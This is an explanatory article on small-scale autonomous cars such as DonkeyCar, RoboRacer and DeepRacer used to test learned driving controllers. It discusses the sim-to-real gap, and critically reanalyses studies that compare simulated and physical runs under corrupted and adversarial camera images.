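# Small Autonomous Cars as Testbeds for Learned Driving Controllers: Safety and Reliability of the Evidence

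## What the small cars are and how learned controllers drive them

A small-scale autonomous car is a radio-controlled car, usually between a tenth and an eighteenth of full size, that carries sensors and a computer so that software can drive it. Universities, companies and hobbyists use these cars for indoor racing, teaching and experiments. Some cars use software that follows rules engineers wrote. Others use a learned controller, which is a neural network trained on data or by trial and error to turn sensor readings into steering and sometimes throttle. Researchers also call this network a policy.

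Nobody can tell whether a network drives safely by reading its many thousands of numerical weights, so most of the evidence comes from letting it drive. Doing this in a full-size car is expensive and can hurt someone. A simulator costs almost nothing to use, but it only approximates a car. A small car is a compromise between the two, with real tyres, a real camera and crashes that rarely matter. If a learned controller drives a small car round a track without hitting anything, the run shows at least that one network, on one car and one floor, in one set of lighting conditions, coped with real sensor noise and real grip for as long as the run lasted. Further evidence is needed to claim that it would do so again on another day, that the simulator had predicted it, or that a full-size car would behave the same way. What would count as evidence depends a good deal on how the cars work.

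### The platforms

Research vehicles range from about 3 cm across to nearly a metre long, according to *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars* (Li, Auerbach and Okhrin, 2024), which draws on more than 250 papers. The most common scale is 1:10, also a standard scale for hobby cars. Three platforms of roughly this kind matter most for learned driving, and a fourth provides a useful contrast.

DonkeyCar is a free software package with instructions for converting almost any radio-controlled car to drive itself. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a bank-card-sized computer, and its main sensor is a single camera. The project is still active. Donkeycar's *How to Build a Donkey®* calls for the Raspberry Pi 5, and the documentation describes current use in high schools and universities.

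F1TENTH began at the University of Pennsylvania in 2016 and is now called RoboRacer. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) described the name change as recent. Older papers that say F1TENTH or F1/10 mean the same platform, but their cars may have different parts. RoboRacer's *Bill of Materials* is now based on a Traxxas Slash chassis and an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier NX computer, and it marks the earlier build, with a Jetson TX2, as deprecated. RoboRacer reports that more than 90 universities use its teaching materials. AutoDRIVE Ecosystem's *RoboRacer Sim Racing League @ ICRA 2026* announced the 27th RoboRacer competition for the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation, along with a league in which teams race a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular car and track.

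DeepRacer is a 1:18 car from Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business). AWS launched it in 2018 and ran a racing league for six years, with more than 560,000 participants by the company's figures. According to the post summaries on AWS's *Artificial Intelligence* blog, the final championship took place at the company's re:Invent conference in 2024, and the student portal closed in September 2025. As of 15 December 2025, AWS no longer offers DeepRacer as a service in its console or sells the cars on amazon.com. The software is now an open-source product that customers run in their own AWS accounts, and AWS's *Overview* (2026) still describes downloading trained models to a physical car. The company's flagship contest is now the AI League, whose 2026 championship challenges are fine-tuning AI models and building software agents, neither of which involves a car (AWS, 2025).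 A laboratory that wants to repeat a published DeepRacer experiment can easily get the software but has to find a used car or build a substitute.

Duckietown started at MIT in 2016. Its vehicles, Duckiebots, turn by driving one wheel faster than the other, whereas DonkeyCar, F1TENTH and DeepRacer use Ackermann steering, as road cars do, in which the front wheels swivel, the inner one more sharply than the outer. A Duckiebot can pivot on the spot to get out of positions in which a car would be stuck, so a lane-keeping result on a Duckiebot is weaker evidence about vehicles with Ackermann steering. Charles and colleagues listed Duckietown as active in 2025.

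*DeepRacer* (Balaji, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), in which AWS engineers introduced their car, gives prices for all four platforms. Li and colleagues give later prices for DonkeyCar and F1TENTH.

| Platform | Scale | Sensors | Onboard computer | Cost (US dollars) | Simulator | Usual training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DonkeyCar | 1:10 or 1:16; smaller 1:28 builds exist | Camera; LiDAR and others optional | Raspberry Pi or Jetson Nano | 200 (2019); 350 (2024) | Yes, comes with the software | Imitation of a human driver |
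| F1TENTH / RoboRacer | 1:10 | 2D LiDAR, motion sensor; camera optional | NVIDIA Jetson | 3,600 (2019); 3,800 (2024) | Several, in 2D and 3D | No single one; many teams run hand-written controllers |
| DeepRacer | 1:18 | Camera; second camera and LiDAR as an upgrade | Intel Atom | 400 (2019) | Yes, built on the Gazebo robot simulator | Reinforcement learning in simulation |
| Duckietown | Small two-wheel-drive robot, no car scale | Camera, motion sensor, wheel encoders, distance sensor | Raspberry Pi or Jetson Nano | 150 (2019) | Yes | No single one; lane keeping from the camera is a common task |

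LiDAR measures distance with a laser, and wheel encoders measure how far the wheels have turned. Charles and colleagues list Donkeycar as having no simulator, but Donkeycar's *About Donkey®* describes one that people can use before building a car.

### Why researchers use them

Researchers use small cars partly because they are cheap. The most expensive one in the table costs less than $4,000. Li and colleagues add that regulations often restrict testing on public roads, which limits how much smaller institutions and individual researchers can contribute to developing full-size vehicles.

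Small cars also make crashes less serious. *Teaching Autonomous Systems Hands-On* (Betz, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), an account of the F1TENTH course by people who run it, gives the purpose of the car as "safe and rapid experimentation". However, Donkeycar's building guide warns that even 1:16 cars are fast and heavy enough to damage themselves or something else, and it treats only the 1:28 cars as free of this risk. Still, researchers can tolerate frequent minor damage, such as a broken bumper, and a controller's failures are often the most informative thing about it.

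A small track also lets researchers repeat a test. Balaji and colleagues had one of their simulated tracks printed on carpet at the same dimensions, and put barriers around it to hide the rest of the room from the camera. Nobody can reproduce a public road this way. The cars are harder to reproduce than the track. In AWS's *DeepRacer* (2024), a competitor in the company's league complains that the hobby chassis under the DeepRacer lacks precision and is hard to calibrate, so a car with its steering set straight still pulls to one side. Two nominally identical cars may pull differently.

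The makers present these cars mostly as teaching tools. The DonkeyCar project names hobbyists and students as its users. AWS calls DeepRacer an "educational ecosystem", though it also invites users to experiment with methods for moving a controller from simulation to a real car. RoboRacer aims to foster "interest, excitement, and critical thinking" about autonomous systems, and lists research as one of its four activities, along with building, learning and racing. Papers disagree about how the small cars relate to full-size vehicles. Betz and colleagues call the F1TENTH hardware very close to a real vehicle, while Li and colleagues say that these platforms are not meant for transfer to real-size cars.

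### One control cycle

When software drives any of these cars, it repeats the same loop of sensing, computing and acting many times a second. DeepRacer's loop is the easiest to follow because Balaji and colleagues describe it in detail.

The camera takes a picture. Software shrinks it to 160 by 120 pixels and removes the colour, leaving 19,200 brightness values, which go into a five-layer network. The first three layers are convolutional, which means they scan the image for small local patterns, such as a stretch of white line. The last two combine the results into a score for each of ten possible actions (five steering angles, each at two throttle levels). The car takes the action with the highest score. A calibration step, which someone has to do for each car, converts that action into electrical commands. The steering servo, a small motor that holds a set angle, turns the front wheels,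 and a speed controller sets the power to the drive motor. The car moves, the camera takes another picture, and the loop repeats.

Balaji and colleagues ran this loop 15 times a second. AWS's product documentation page *Simulated-to-real performance gaps* gives a rate of about 10. Balaji and colleagues report a speed of 1.6 metres a second for their car, which would travel about 11 cm between decisions at the higher rate and 16 cm at the lower. The delay between sensing and acting is called latency, and its variation from cycle to cycle is called jitter. Both depend on the onboard computer.

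The network also has no memory. As the league competitor points out, the standard single-camera DeepRacer processes each image without using earlier images or any information about the car's state, so each image would produce the same output if the sequence were reversed. The network therefore has no direct measure of the car's speed. If two moments look alike to the camera, the network will steer the same way in both, even if the car is moving twice as fast in one of them and needs a different response.

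DonkeyCar organises the loop as a chain of software parts that run in order and read from and write to a shared memory. One part fetches the image, another runs the network, and another drives the motors. At the end of the chain, a small circuit board sends the throttle and steering signals on separate channels. This design is convenient for experiments because researchers can change the controller by replacing one part and leaving the rest of the car unchanged.

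The F1TENTH car's LiDAR sweeps a laser across a horizontal plane and returns a list of distances to whatever it hits. Most of the F1TENTH teaching software is modular, with separate parts for perception, planning and control. One program compares the distances with a stored map to locate the car, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a tracking program finds the steering angle that will take the car to a point a little way ahead on that path. An end-to-end system replaces these parts with a single network that turns sensor readings into commands. Charles and colleagues mention TinyLidarNet, a lightweight example for 2D LiDAR. DeepRacer's network is also end-to-end. When a modular car hits a wall, the engineer can check whether it misjudged its position or planned a bad path. With an end-to-end car, the engineer has the input distances and the output steering, but usually little in between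 that a person can interpret.

### Learning from a driver and learning from a reward

Donkeycar's best-known autopilot learns by imitation. According to Donkeycar's *Create an Autopilot*, a person drives the car round the track while the software saves 20 records a second. Each record holds a camera image and the steering and throttle values at that moment, so ten minutes of driving yields 12,000 records. Training then adjusts the network's weights, over many passes through the data, until the steering and throttle it predicts for each image are close to the recorded values. A common measure of closeness is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded values.

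The network learns to copy the recorded driving, including its mistakes. Donkeycar's *Train an autopilot with Keras* warns that if the driver ran off the track during recording, the trained model will reproduce some of that behavior, and it recommends using a button to erase the last few records after a mistake. However, laps in which the driver never strays contain no examples of returning from the edge, so a network trained only on such laps may recover poorly once the car has drifted.

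DeepRacer learns by reinforcement, that is, by trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The user writes the reward as a short program. In the first of AWS's examples the program looks at the sideways distance *d* between the car and the centre line of the track, and compares it with the width *w* of the track:

- reward 1 if *d* is at most 0.1*w*
- reward 0.5 if *d* is at most 0.25*w*
- reward 0.1 if *d* is at most 0.5*w*
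- reward 0.001 beyond that, where the car has probably left the track

On a track one metre wide, the car earns the full reward while it stays within 10 cm of the centre line. (A similar measure, the cross-track error, is the sideways distance between the car and the centre of its lane.) The car starts by acting at random. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the car leaves the track or finishes the lap, and after every 20 episodes the training program updates the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The program tries to maximise reward over time, measured by a sum of the form *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and *γ* is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. During training, a second network estimates this sum from the image, but only the first network is put on the car.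 Balaji and colleagues report that training a controller to drive slowly, at half a metre per second, takes less than five minutes, and that the whole process up to a test on the real car takes under half an hour.

The example reward does not account for speed or comfort. Because the car collects reward at every step, a slow lap earns more reward than a fast one. The reward also does not penalize weaving from side to side within the 10 cm band. AWS offers another version that discourages zigzagging by cutting the reward by a fifth whenever the steering angle exceeds 15 degrees. A high score in training therefore means that the controller did well by the chosen formula, which may or may not capture safe driving.

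All of this learning happens in the simulator. AWS's FAQ says that the car cannot train on a real track because the feedback that training needs exists only in simulation. The reward program, for example, uses *d*, which is always available in the simulator but which a real car with one camera cannot measure. The finished network therefore goes onto the car without further training, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. To make the transfer more likely to succeed, they often use domain randomisation, varying the simulator's physics, images or noise from one episode to the next so that the controller learns to tolerate differences.

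### Tests, and the gap between simulator and car

Researchers can test a controller offline or in closed loop. In an offline test, the car does not move, and the researcher compares each of the network's predictions with what the human driver did in recorded data, usually data not used in training. In a closed-loop test, the controller's commands move a real or simulated car and so change what it senses next.

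A network can drive badly on the track despite a low offline error, or well despite a higher one. For example, a network that always steers very slightly too far left has a tiny offline error on every image, because every image comes from a lap that a person drove well. On the track, the same error moves the car to the left, and what happens next depends on how the network responds to the view from there. If it steers back, the bias hardly matters. If its training data included no such view, its next error may be larger, and the car may leave the track within a couple of seconds. An offline score does not show which will happen, so it is an easy way to discard hopeless networks but only weak evidence of safety.

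Another problem with closed-loop tests in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the matching physical test. It consists of a perception gap, which comes from the simulated sensors, and an actuation gap, which comes from the simulated motion of the vehicle. The league competitor's article catalogues both well, but it is based on one person's experience with DeepRacer, not on a controlled experiment.

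The simulated camera always produces a sharp image, while the real one picks up reflections from a shiny track and spectators behind a low barrier. In dim light, motion blur can make the dashed centre line look solid, and the network may then confuse it with the edge lines. The simulated car is also mechanically crude. It has no suspension or differentials, and its tyres are rigid cylinders. Its front wheels turn up to 30 degrees, compared with a little over 20 on the real car, yet the real car nevertheless seems to turn more tightly. When the simulated car takes a corner too fast, its back end slides out and it spins, whereas the real car runs wide and may roll over. Counting spins in the simulator therefore measures a failure that is rare in the real car.

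The split into two parts is useful, but the parts overlap. The real DeepRacer is heavy and top-heavy, so it leans in fast corners and tilts the horizon in the camera image. The vehicle's motion therefore affects perception. The competitor also suspects that some of the errors cancel out, so correcting only one could make the driving worse. If that is right, even a controller that works well when moved from the simulator to the car may be succeeding partly by luck, and a change to either one could make it fail.

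The gap between simulation and the real car can mislead researchers in two ways when they use simulation to decide whether a controller is fit to drive. False confidence occurs when a controller passes in simulation but fails on the car, and a false alarm occurs when a controller fails in simulation but would have succeeded on the car. False confidence is worse for safety, but researchers tend to discover it when they run the controller on the car and it crashes. False alarms are easier to miss. A team that tries only the controllers that did well in simulation will never see one, and may overestimate its simulator's accuracy. To count both kinds of error, researchers have to run the same controllers through the same tests in simulation and on the car, including the controllers that did poorly in simulation. This also reveals ranking reversals, where the best controller in simulation does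 worse than a rival on the car.

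## The same tests run in simulation and on a DonkeyCar

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made this kind of comparison, which they describe as the first to use complete driving runs on a physical car. They drove a 1:16 DonkeyCar round an indoor track and its digital twin round a simulated copy of the track, and recorded how well each one drove and when it failed. The paper later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, and researchers still use it as a reference point. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), which Stocco co-wrote, reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and tries out its classification on ten studies, including *Mind the Gap!* Only 56 of the 235 studies aimed just to measure the gap. The rest tried to reduce it, with or without measuring it.

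### The car, the twin and the six networks

The track was 11 m long and 52 cm wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. To build the twin, Stocco and colleagues imported a photograph of the track into the simulator, gave the virtual camera the same height, field of view and frame rate as the real one, and calibrated the steering so that full lock was 25 degrees in both. At its top speed of 1.4 metres a second, the car takes about eight seconds to complete a lap and travels about 7 cm between camera images.

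The team tested three network designs that steer from camera images. NVIDIA designed DAVE-2, while Chauffeur and Epoch came from a public competition run by the online education company Udacity. DAVE-2 and Epoch treat each image separately, but Chauffeur also uses information from the previous 100 images. All three learn by imitation. A person drove 30 laps on the real track and 30 in the simulator, and the team trained each design once on each set, producing three networks for the car and three for the simulator.

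Each network then drove 50 laps in its own environment without leaving the track. The first 25 laps were statistically indistinguishable from the second 25, so the driving was at least stable in normal conditions. The team recharged the car's battery whenever it fell below 11.8 volts, because the driving got worse at lower voltages.

### Finding the car's position from its camera

The simulator reports the car's position, but a real DonkeyCar does not, so the team had to estimate the real car's cross-track error from the camera images.

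The researchers first trained CycleGAN on 5,361 simulator images and 6,639 images from the real camera. This network learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. Next they drove the simulated car for five laps, each at a different fixed distance from the centre line, and used CycleGAN to make the resulting images look real. Each translated image kept the exact position that the simulator had recorded for the original. Finally, they trained another network to estimate position from the translated images and used it to estimate the real car's position from its camera images.

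To check the estimates, they placed the real car by hand at the same five distances from the centre. The average error was 2.34 cm, or 4% of the width of the road. The car counts as off the track when it is more than 26 cm from the centre, so an error of this size should rarely change the verdict on a lap. It matters more when detecting small differences in driving. The check was somewhat easier than the real task, because the car stood still and its images had no motion blur.

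### Normal laps

Stocco and colleagues compared the steering angle, the cross-track error and the network's uncertainty over the 50 laps. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network *n* times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. The uncertainty is the variance of the *n* steering outputs, so the network counts as confident if they are nearly the same.

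For all three designs, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the car were statistically indistinguishable. The distributions of cross-track error and uncertainty differed, with higher uncertainty on the car. The real car's plotted paths were less smooth, with sharper and more frequent corrections. The team suggests that real images are noisier and that the real car takes time to respond to the network's output, a delay the simulator left out.

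The steering distributions can match even when the paths differ, because any car that completes a lap of a closed track has to turn through the same total angle, and the distribution doesn't show where on the track the car used each steering angle. A car that turns into every bend slightly late and drifts wide may use almost the same set of angles as a car that turns in on time. Stocco and colleagues write that if they had looked only at steering, they would have wrongly concluded that the simulator matched the car well. An offline test can't reveal the difference either, since it never produces a path. Many studies could still make this sort of mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of 235 studies reported more than one of four families of measures: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

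The evidence for the mismatch in position has limits and comes mostly from Chauffeur, where the difference was large. It was small for DAVE-2 and negligible for Epoch. Fifty laps produce roughly 8,000 images, enough to make a trivial difference statistically significant. The simulator's positions are also exact, while the car's are estimates that are off by 2 cm on average, and this noise alone could produce a detectable difference. Uncertainty increased greatly for Epoch, slightly for Chauffeur and negligibly for DAVE-2. Stocco and colleagues propose that the higher uncertainty helps to explain the different paths, but it rose most for Epoch, whose position hardly changed.

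### Different networks in each environment

A more basic problem is that no network drove both the car and the twin. The two versions of DAVE-2 had the same structure but were trained on different laps. Imitation learning copies the driver, so if the person drove the real car less smoothly than the simulated one, the real car would have taken rougher paths even if the simulator had been perfect. Training also involves chance, such as random starting weights, so even two networks trained on the same laps would drive somewhat differently.

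Training a separate network for each environment gives two competent drivers to compare, whereas a network that has only seen real images may drive badly in a simulator simply because the images look unfamiliar. But this experiment compares two whole processes, each consisting of collecting laps, training a network and driving it, so it cannot show whether testing a particular network in a simulator predicts how that network will drive on the car. A useful control would be to train several networks on separate sets of real laps and test them all on the car. If their results differed from one another as often as the car's results differed from the simulator's, the simulator would not be the cause. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes the broader criticism that earlier studies on small vehicles mostly documented the gap without isolating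 its causes. Mixed-reality tests are one way to isolate them.

The uncertainty comparison has another flaw. The team ran each image through the network 64 times in simulation but only 16 times on the car, because the car had limited graphics memory. With 16 samples, the estimate for any one image is about twice as noisy, but it is not higher on average. If the variance is calculated by dividing by *n*, its expected value is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, which is 98% for 64 samples and 94% for 16, so the smaller sample should have slightly lowered the uncertainty measured on the car. The unequal sampling is therefore a poor explanation for the higher uncertainty on the car, and the use of separate networks is a better one.

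### Corrupted and adversarial images

No network failed on normal laps, so Stocco and colleagues had to provoke failures. In both environments, they used software to alter the camera images in the same way before the network received them. For example, a program drew fog onto the real car's images.

The tests used two kinds of altered images. Corrupted images have general damage such as noise, blur, fog or low contrast. The team tested 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths on three network designs, for a total of 285 settings. Adversarial images are made by an attacker who knows the network. In these tests, a program added the same pattern, computed from the network's own training images, to every image to push the steering to one side. The team applied this attack either for the whole lap or only near one of the bends. Six configurations at two strengths on the three designs gave 36 settings.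 Each setting was run for one lap in simulation and one on the car, for a total of 642 runs.

They scored each run for severity, with the track divided into five sectors numbered *s* = 0 to 4:

- 0 if the car completed the lap without leaving the track
- 1 + (5 − *s*) if it left the track in sector *s* but recovered and finished
- 10 + (5 − *s*) if it left the track in sector *s* and did not recover

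The worst possible score is 15, for a car that leaves the track for good in the first sector.

Of the 285 pairs of corruption runs, 165 were equally severe in both environments, 76 were worse on the car and 44 were worse in simulation. Stocco and colleagues conclude that nearly 60% of the results carry over from simulation to the car. Requiring equal severity is a strict standard, because a pair counts as a disagreement if the car leaves the track for good in the second sector in simulation and in the third in reality.

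Passes and failures are more useful for deciding whether a network is fit to drive. The paper reports 86 tests that the networks passed in simulation. The car failed 25 of these, 21 of them severely, which gives a false-confidence rate of 29%. The paper does not report false alarms, where a network fails in simulation but passes on the car, but its other figures allow an estimate. The car passed 79 corruption settings in all, and 61 of these were among the 86, so there must have been about 18 false alarms. (The number is approximate because the paper's breakdown by type of corruption contains 88 passes in simulation, not 86.) On this estimate, the simulation and car results matched in about 85% of pairs. Chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement, because most settings were harsh enough to cause failure in both.

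So a failure in simulation was a much better guide to the car's result than a pass was. About nine in ten of the settings that failed in simulation also failed on the car, but so did almost three in ten of those that passed. These rates depend on the mix of settings and would be different with milder corruptions. Each setting also had only one lap in each environment, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance, and it would take repeated runs to tell how many.

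Adding up the paper's results for the three designs shows where the car did worse. A severe failure here means the car did not recover.

| Type of corruption | Settings | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps on the car | Severe failures in simulation | Severe failures on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 | 50 | 49 |
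| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 | 21 | 36 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 | 152 | 191 |

Stocco and colleagues write that failures were more frequent on the car. The total was only slightly higher, at 206 failures against 197 in simulation, and Epoch failed less often on the car. Severe failures rose clearly, and blur and lighting account for 36 of the 39 extra ones. This may be because a moving camera in a real room already produces some blur and uneven light, which add to the artificial corruption. With noise, weather and reduced resolution, the simulator's totals were close to the car's.

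The three designs also ranked differently in simulation and on the car under lighting changes (brightness, contrast and saturation). Epoch had the worst average severity in simulation (7.9, against 5.4 for DAVE-2 and 7.0 for Chauffeur) but the best on the car (8.5, against 11.2 and 12.6). A team that chose its network by simulated lighting tests would have picked DAVE-2 and rejected Epoch, which performed best on the car. These averages come from only 15 settings per design, and across all corruptions combined, the three designs ranked in the same order in both environments.

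Adversarial attacks, by contrast, never had worse results on the car than in simulation. Of the 36 pairs, 20 were equally severe and 16 were worse in simulation. Chauffeur failed under eight of its 12 attacks in simulation and under none on the car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are harder to attack because they vary more. They conclude that developers can test for adversarial attacks in simulation alone.

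That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. DAVE-2 scored the maximum of 15 in all 12 of its simulated runs, so the car could not have done worse, and these 12 pairs make up more than half of the 20 ties. The team also computed each attack from the training images of the network under attack, so the car's networks faced different and possibly weaker patterns than the simulator's. The result does show that a failure in simulation can be a false alarm, since at least ten of the 32 simulated failures did not occur on the car.

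The group has since tried many more alterations, but in simulators. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) reports tests of 33 kinds of alteration at five intensities. The most damaging cut the rate of successful runs by 54% and 76%. Without matching runs on a car, these figures cannot show whether the simulators still understate the effects of blur and lighting.

### Choosing which tests to repeat on the car

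Repeating every simulated pass on the car is slow because a physical test takes five minutes on average, according to Stocco and colleagues. They therefore checked whether any measurement from the simulated run could indicate that a pass was unreliable. They found that uncertainty was useful for this, unlike steering and cross-track error.

The rule they tried is simple. Take the tests that the network passed in simulation, and repeat on the car only those in which its uncertainty was above the median. Applied to the 86 passes, it gives these results:

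| | Failed on the car | Passed on the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median: repeat on the car | 21 | 21 | 42 |
| Below the median: skip | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Total | 25 | 61 | 86 |

Running only the 42 tests above the median on the car skips 44 of the 86 tests and saves 51% of the physical work. Those 42 tests caught 21 of the 25 failures, while 42 tests chosen at random would have caught about 12. Half of the tests above the median failed on the car, compared with one in eleven of those below it.

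A cut at the median always discards about half of the tests, whether or not uncertainty predicts anything, so the saving is not a finding. The paper gives the saving as 12.83 hours, but 44 tests of five minutes each take 3.7 hours. The published hours match what the same percentages would save on 100 tests per network design, but the team had 37, 30 and 19.

All four failures that the rule missed were severe. The paper describes this as 5% missed, which is four out of all 86 tests, but it is 19% of the 21 severe failures. The second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether a network is safe, since the purpose of the physical tests is to find those failures.

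Most of the rule's successes also come from one design, DAVE-2, where it caught 14 of 16 failures. It caught six of eight for Chauffeur, and Epoch had only one failure to catch. The team chose uncertainty after trying three measures on the same runs, and they did not check the rule on new ones. The rule seems a sensible way to decide which tests to run first on the car, which Stocco and colleagues also recommend, but it is a much weaker reason to skip the other tests altogether.

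### Offline tests, reconsidered

Research in simulators had already suggested that offline tests miss failures. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a simulated car often left its lane even though the network's average steering error had been acceptable in offline tests. The explanation was that small errors add up when the car is moving. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) added another network and reached the same conclusion.

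Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the 2019 work with the DonkeyCar and its twin, and largely disagreed with it. The usual offline score is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the network's steering for image *i* and *y*ᵢ is the correct steering. On a scale where full lock is 1, the network fails if the MAE is 0.1 or more. The 2019 study averaged the error over the entire drive, and this can hide a failure. Suppose the error is 0.02 for five seconds of good driving and 0.2 for the three seconds before the car leaves the road. The average over all eight seconds is just under 0.09, so the network passes. The 2019 study also took its correct steering angles from an autopilot that followed a different path, and so saw different images.

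Stocco and colleagues looked only at the three seconds (63 images) before the car left the track. They matched each image to the most similar one from the same part of the track in the training laps, and treated the person's steering there as correct. They tested two designs, Autumn and Chauffeur, each on 18 failing and 18 normal stretches. On the physical car, the offline and closed-loop verdicts now agreed in 30 of 36 cases for Autumn (83%) and 31 of 36 for Chauffeur (86%). In the simulator, they agreed in 34 cases for Autumn and all 36 for Chauffeur. When the team went back to averaging over the whole drive in the simulator, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and nine of Chauffeur's.

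Most of the remaining disagreements on the car were false alarms, in which the network had a large offline error but drove safely. The team examined Autumn's false alarms and found that the network drove differently from the person. In one bend, the person steered moderately while the network used full lock. An offline test counts any difference from the person's steering as an error, although there are usually several safe ways round a bend.

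This qualifies the claim that offline tests cannot detect failures. The errors are visible in individual predictions if one knows which to examine. But the method identifies the relevant three seconds only after the car has driven off the track, so it explains the failure but does not replace the closed-loop test. Three seconds is also a long window on this track, as the car can cover 4 m in that time, more than a third of a lap. The 36 cases are less varied than their number may suggest, because all of the normal stretches for each network came from a single lap.

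The 2023 study also does not contradict the 2021 finding about normal laps. In those laps, the car and the simulator followed different paths with similar steering, and neither failed, so there was no window before a failure to examine. The 2023 study used the same car and track as the 2021 study and came from the same three researchers. It is a good check on the 2019 method, but it provides no evidence that the 2021 results would hold on another car.

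### Several simulators used together

Stocco and colleagues end the 2021 paper by recommending the use of several digital twins at once, so that each can make up for the others' weaknesses. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) had already run the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two simulators used in the car industry, and the results often disagreed, which gave reason to distrust any single simulator.

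Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, turned the recommendation into a method called digital siblings. They generated thousands of roads, ran them in two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and grouped them by the number of bends and the sharpness of their sharpest bend. For each group, the method predicts a failure rate of *p*₁ × *p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the fractions of roads on which the network fails in each simulator. They also trained each network on images from all the simulators, so the same network drove in each, which removes the main flaw of the 2021 design.

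The team compared the predictions with results from a third simulator, the DonkeyCar twin. For DAVE-2, the combined predictions of the two "sibling" simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, had a correlation of 0.71 with the twin's failure rate, against 0.65 for BeamNG alone and 0.58 for Udacity alone. The siblings together did better than either simulator alone in four of the six combinations of network design and image type. The correlations were lower, between 0.42 and 0.46, when the team translated the images to look like those of the real camera.

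Multiplying the two failure rates can hide real failures. If the network always fails in one simulator and never in the other, the predicted rate is zero. This removes false alarms, as it did for one group of roads with three bends, where the network also drove without failure in the twin. But if the simulator with the failures is the accurate one, the prediction makes an unsafe road look safe. A cautious tester might prefer to try a road on a car whenever the network fails on it in either simulator.

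This comparison did not use the physical car. Biagiola and colleagues justify using the twin instead by citing the 2021 result that steering angles had the same distribution in both. The 2021 study also found that the cross-track errors differed, and warned that the steering result alone would be misleading. Predicting the twin's failures is therefore only a first step towards predicting the car's.

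Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, combine the simulators earlier in the process. Their program, MultiSim, searches for roads that make a network fail by repeatedly altering the most promising ones. It scores every road in two simulators during the search and favours roads that cause problems in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, meaning that they recurred across simulators, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. Nobody tried these roads on a car, so the 70% measures agreement between simulators.

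The results also depend heavily on the choice of simulators, which the averages don't show. For DAVE-2, BeamNG and the DonkeyCar simulator together reached 99%, while Stocco reports 62% and 46% for the two used alone. Pairing BeamNG with Udacity instead gave only 55%. For another network, TCP, the first pair reached 25% and the second 80%. A tester with a new network would not know in advance which pair to use.

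Agreement between simulators helps rule out failures caused by a quirk of one program, but it doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every simulator leaves out the delay between the network's output and the movement of the wheels, they may all pass a network that weaves off a real track, and their agreement will make the result look more trustworthy than it is. Finding such an error requires measurements from a real vehicle. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes an example from tests of the J-turn, a stunt in which a reversing car swings round to face its direction of travel. The researchers drove a real vehicle at a low reverse speed, about 6 metres a second, and compared it with a simulator under matched conditions. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because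 more sideways acceleration produces more roll in a physical vehicle. The researchers could see the fault only by comparing the simulated data with the real data.

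## Replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time

When a controller drives well in simulation and badly on the car, a matched test does not show why, because the images, tyres, motor and delays all change at once. Researchers can narrow down the cause by keeping the controller and task fixed and replacing the simulated parts with real ones in stages. If the outcome changes at one stage, the part they replaced at that stage is probably responsible.

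In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco tested a small car by replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. They used the same trained network at every stage, unlike the 2021 DonkeyCar study.

### From full simulation to the physical car

They ran their tests in four ways:

| Test | Vehicle motion | Surroundings in the sensor data | Obstacles in the sensor data |
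|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Physical | Real | Real | Real |

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car drives around a room while its controller receives images of a virtual track. Cameras at the corners of the track measure the car's position. The simulator moves a virtual copy of the car to the same position and draws the view from the copy's camera. The controller turns that image into a command, the real car carries it out, and the cycle repeats.

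In a mixed-reality test, the simulator draws only the virtual obstacles, leaving the background transparent, and the software overlays the result on the real camera image. For a depth sensor, which measures a distance at every pixel, the software keeps the shorter of the real and simulated distances, because a near object hides a far one.

The table has no row for real images with simulated motion because that test can't be run in closed loop. A real camera only shows the view from where the real car is, so researchers have to make the motion real first. If a failure occurs only when the motion and images are both real, it will appear when the images become real, and researchers will attribute it to the images alone.

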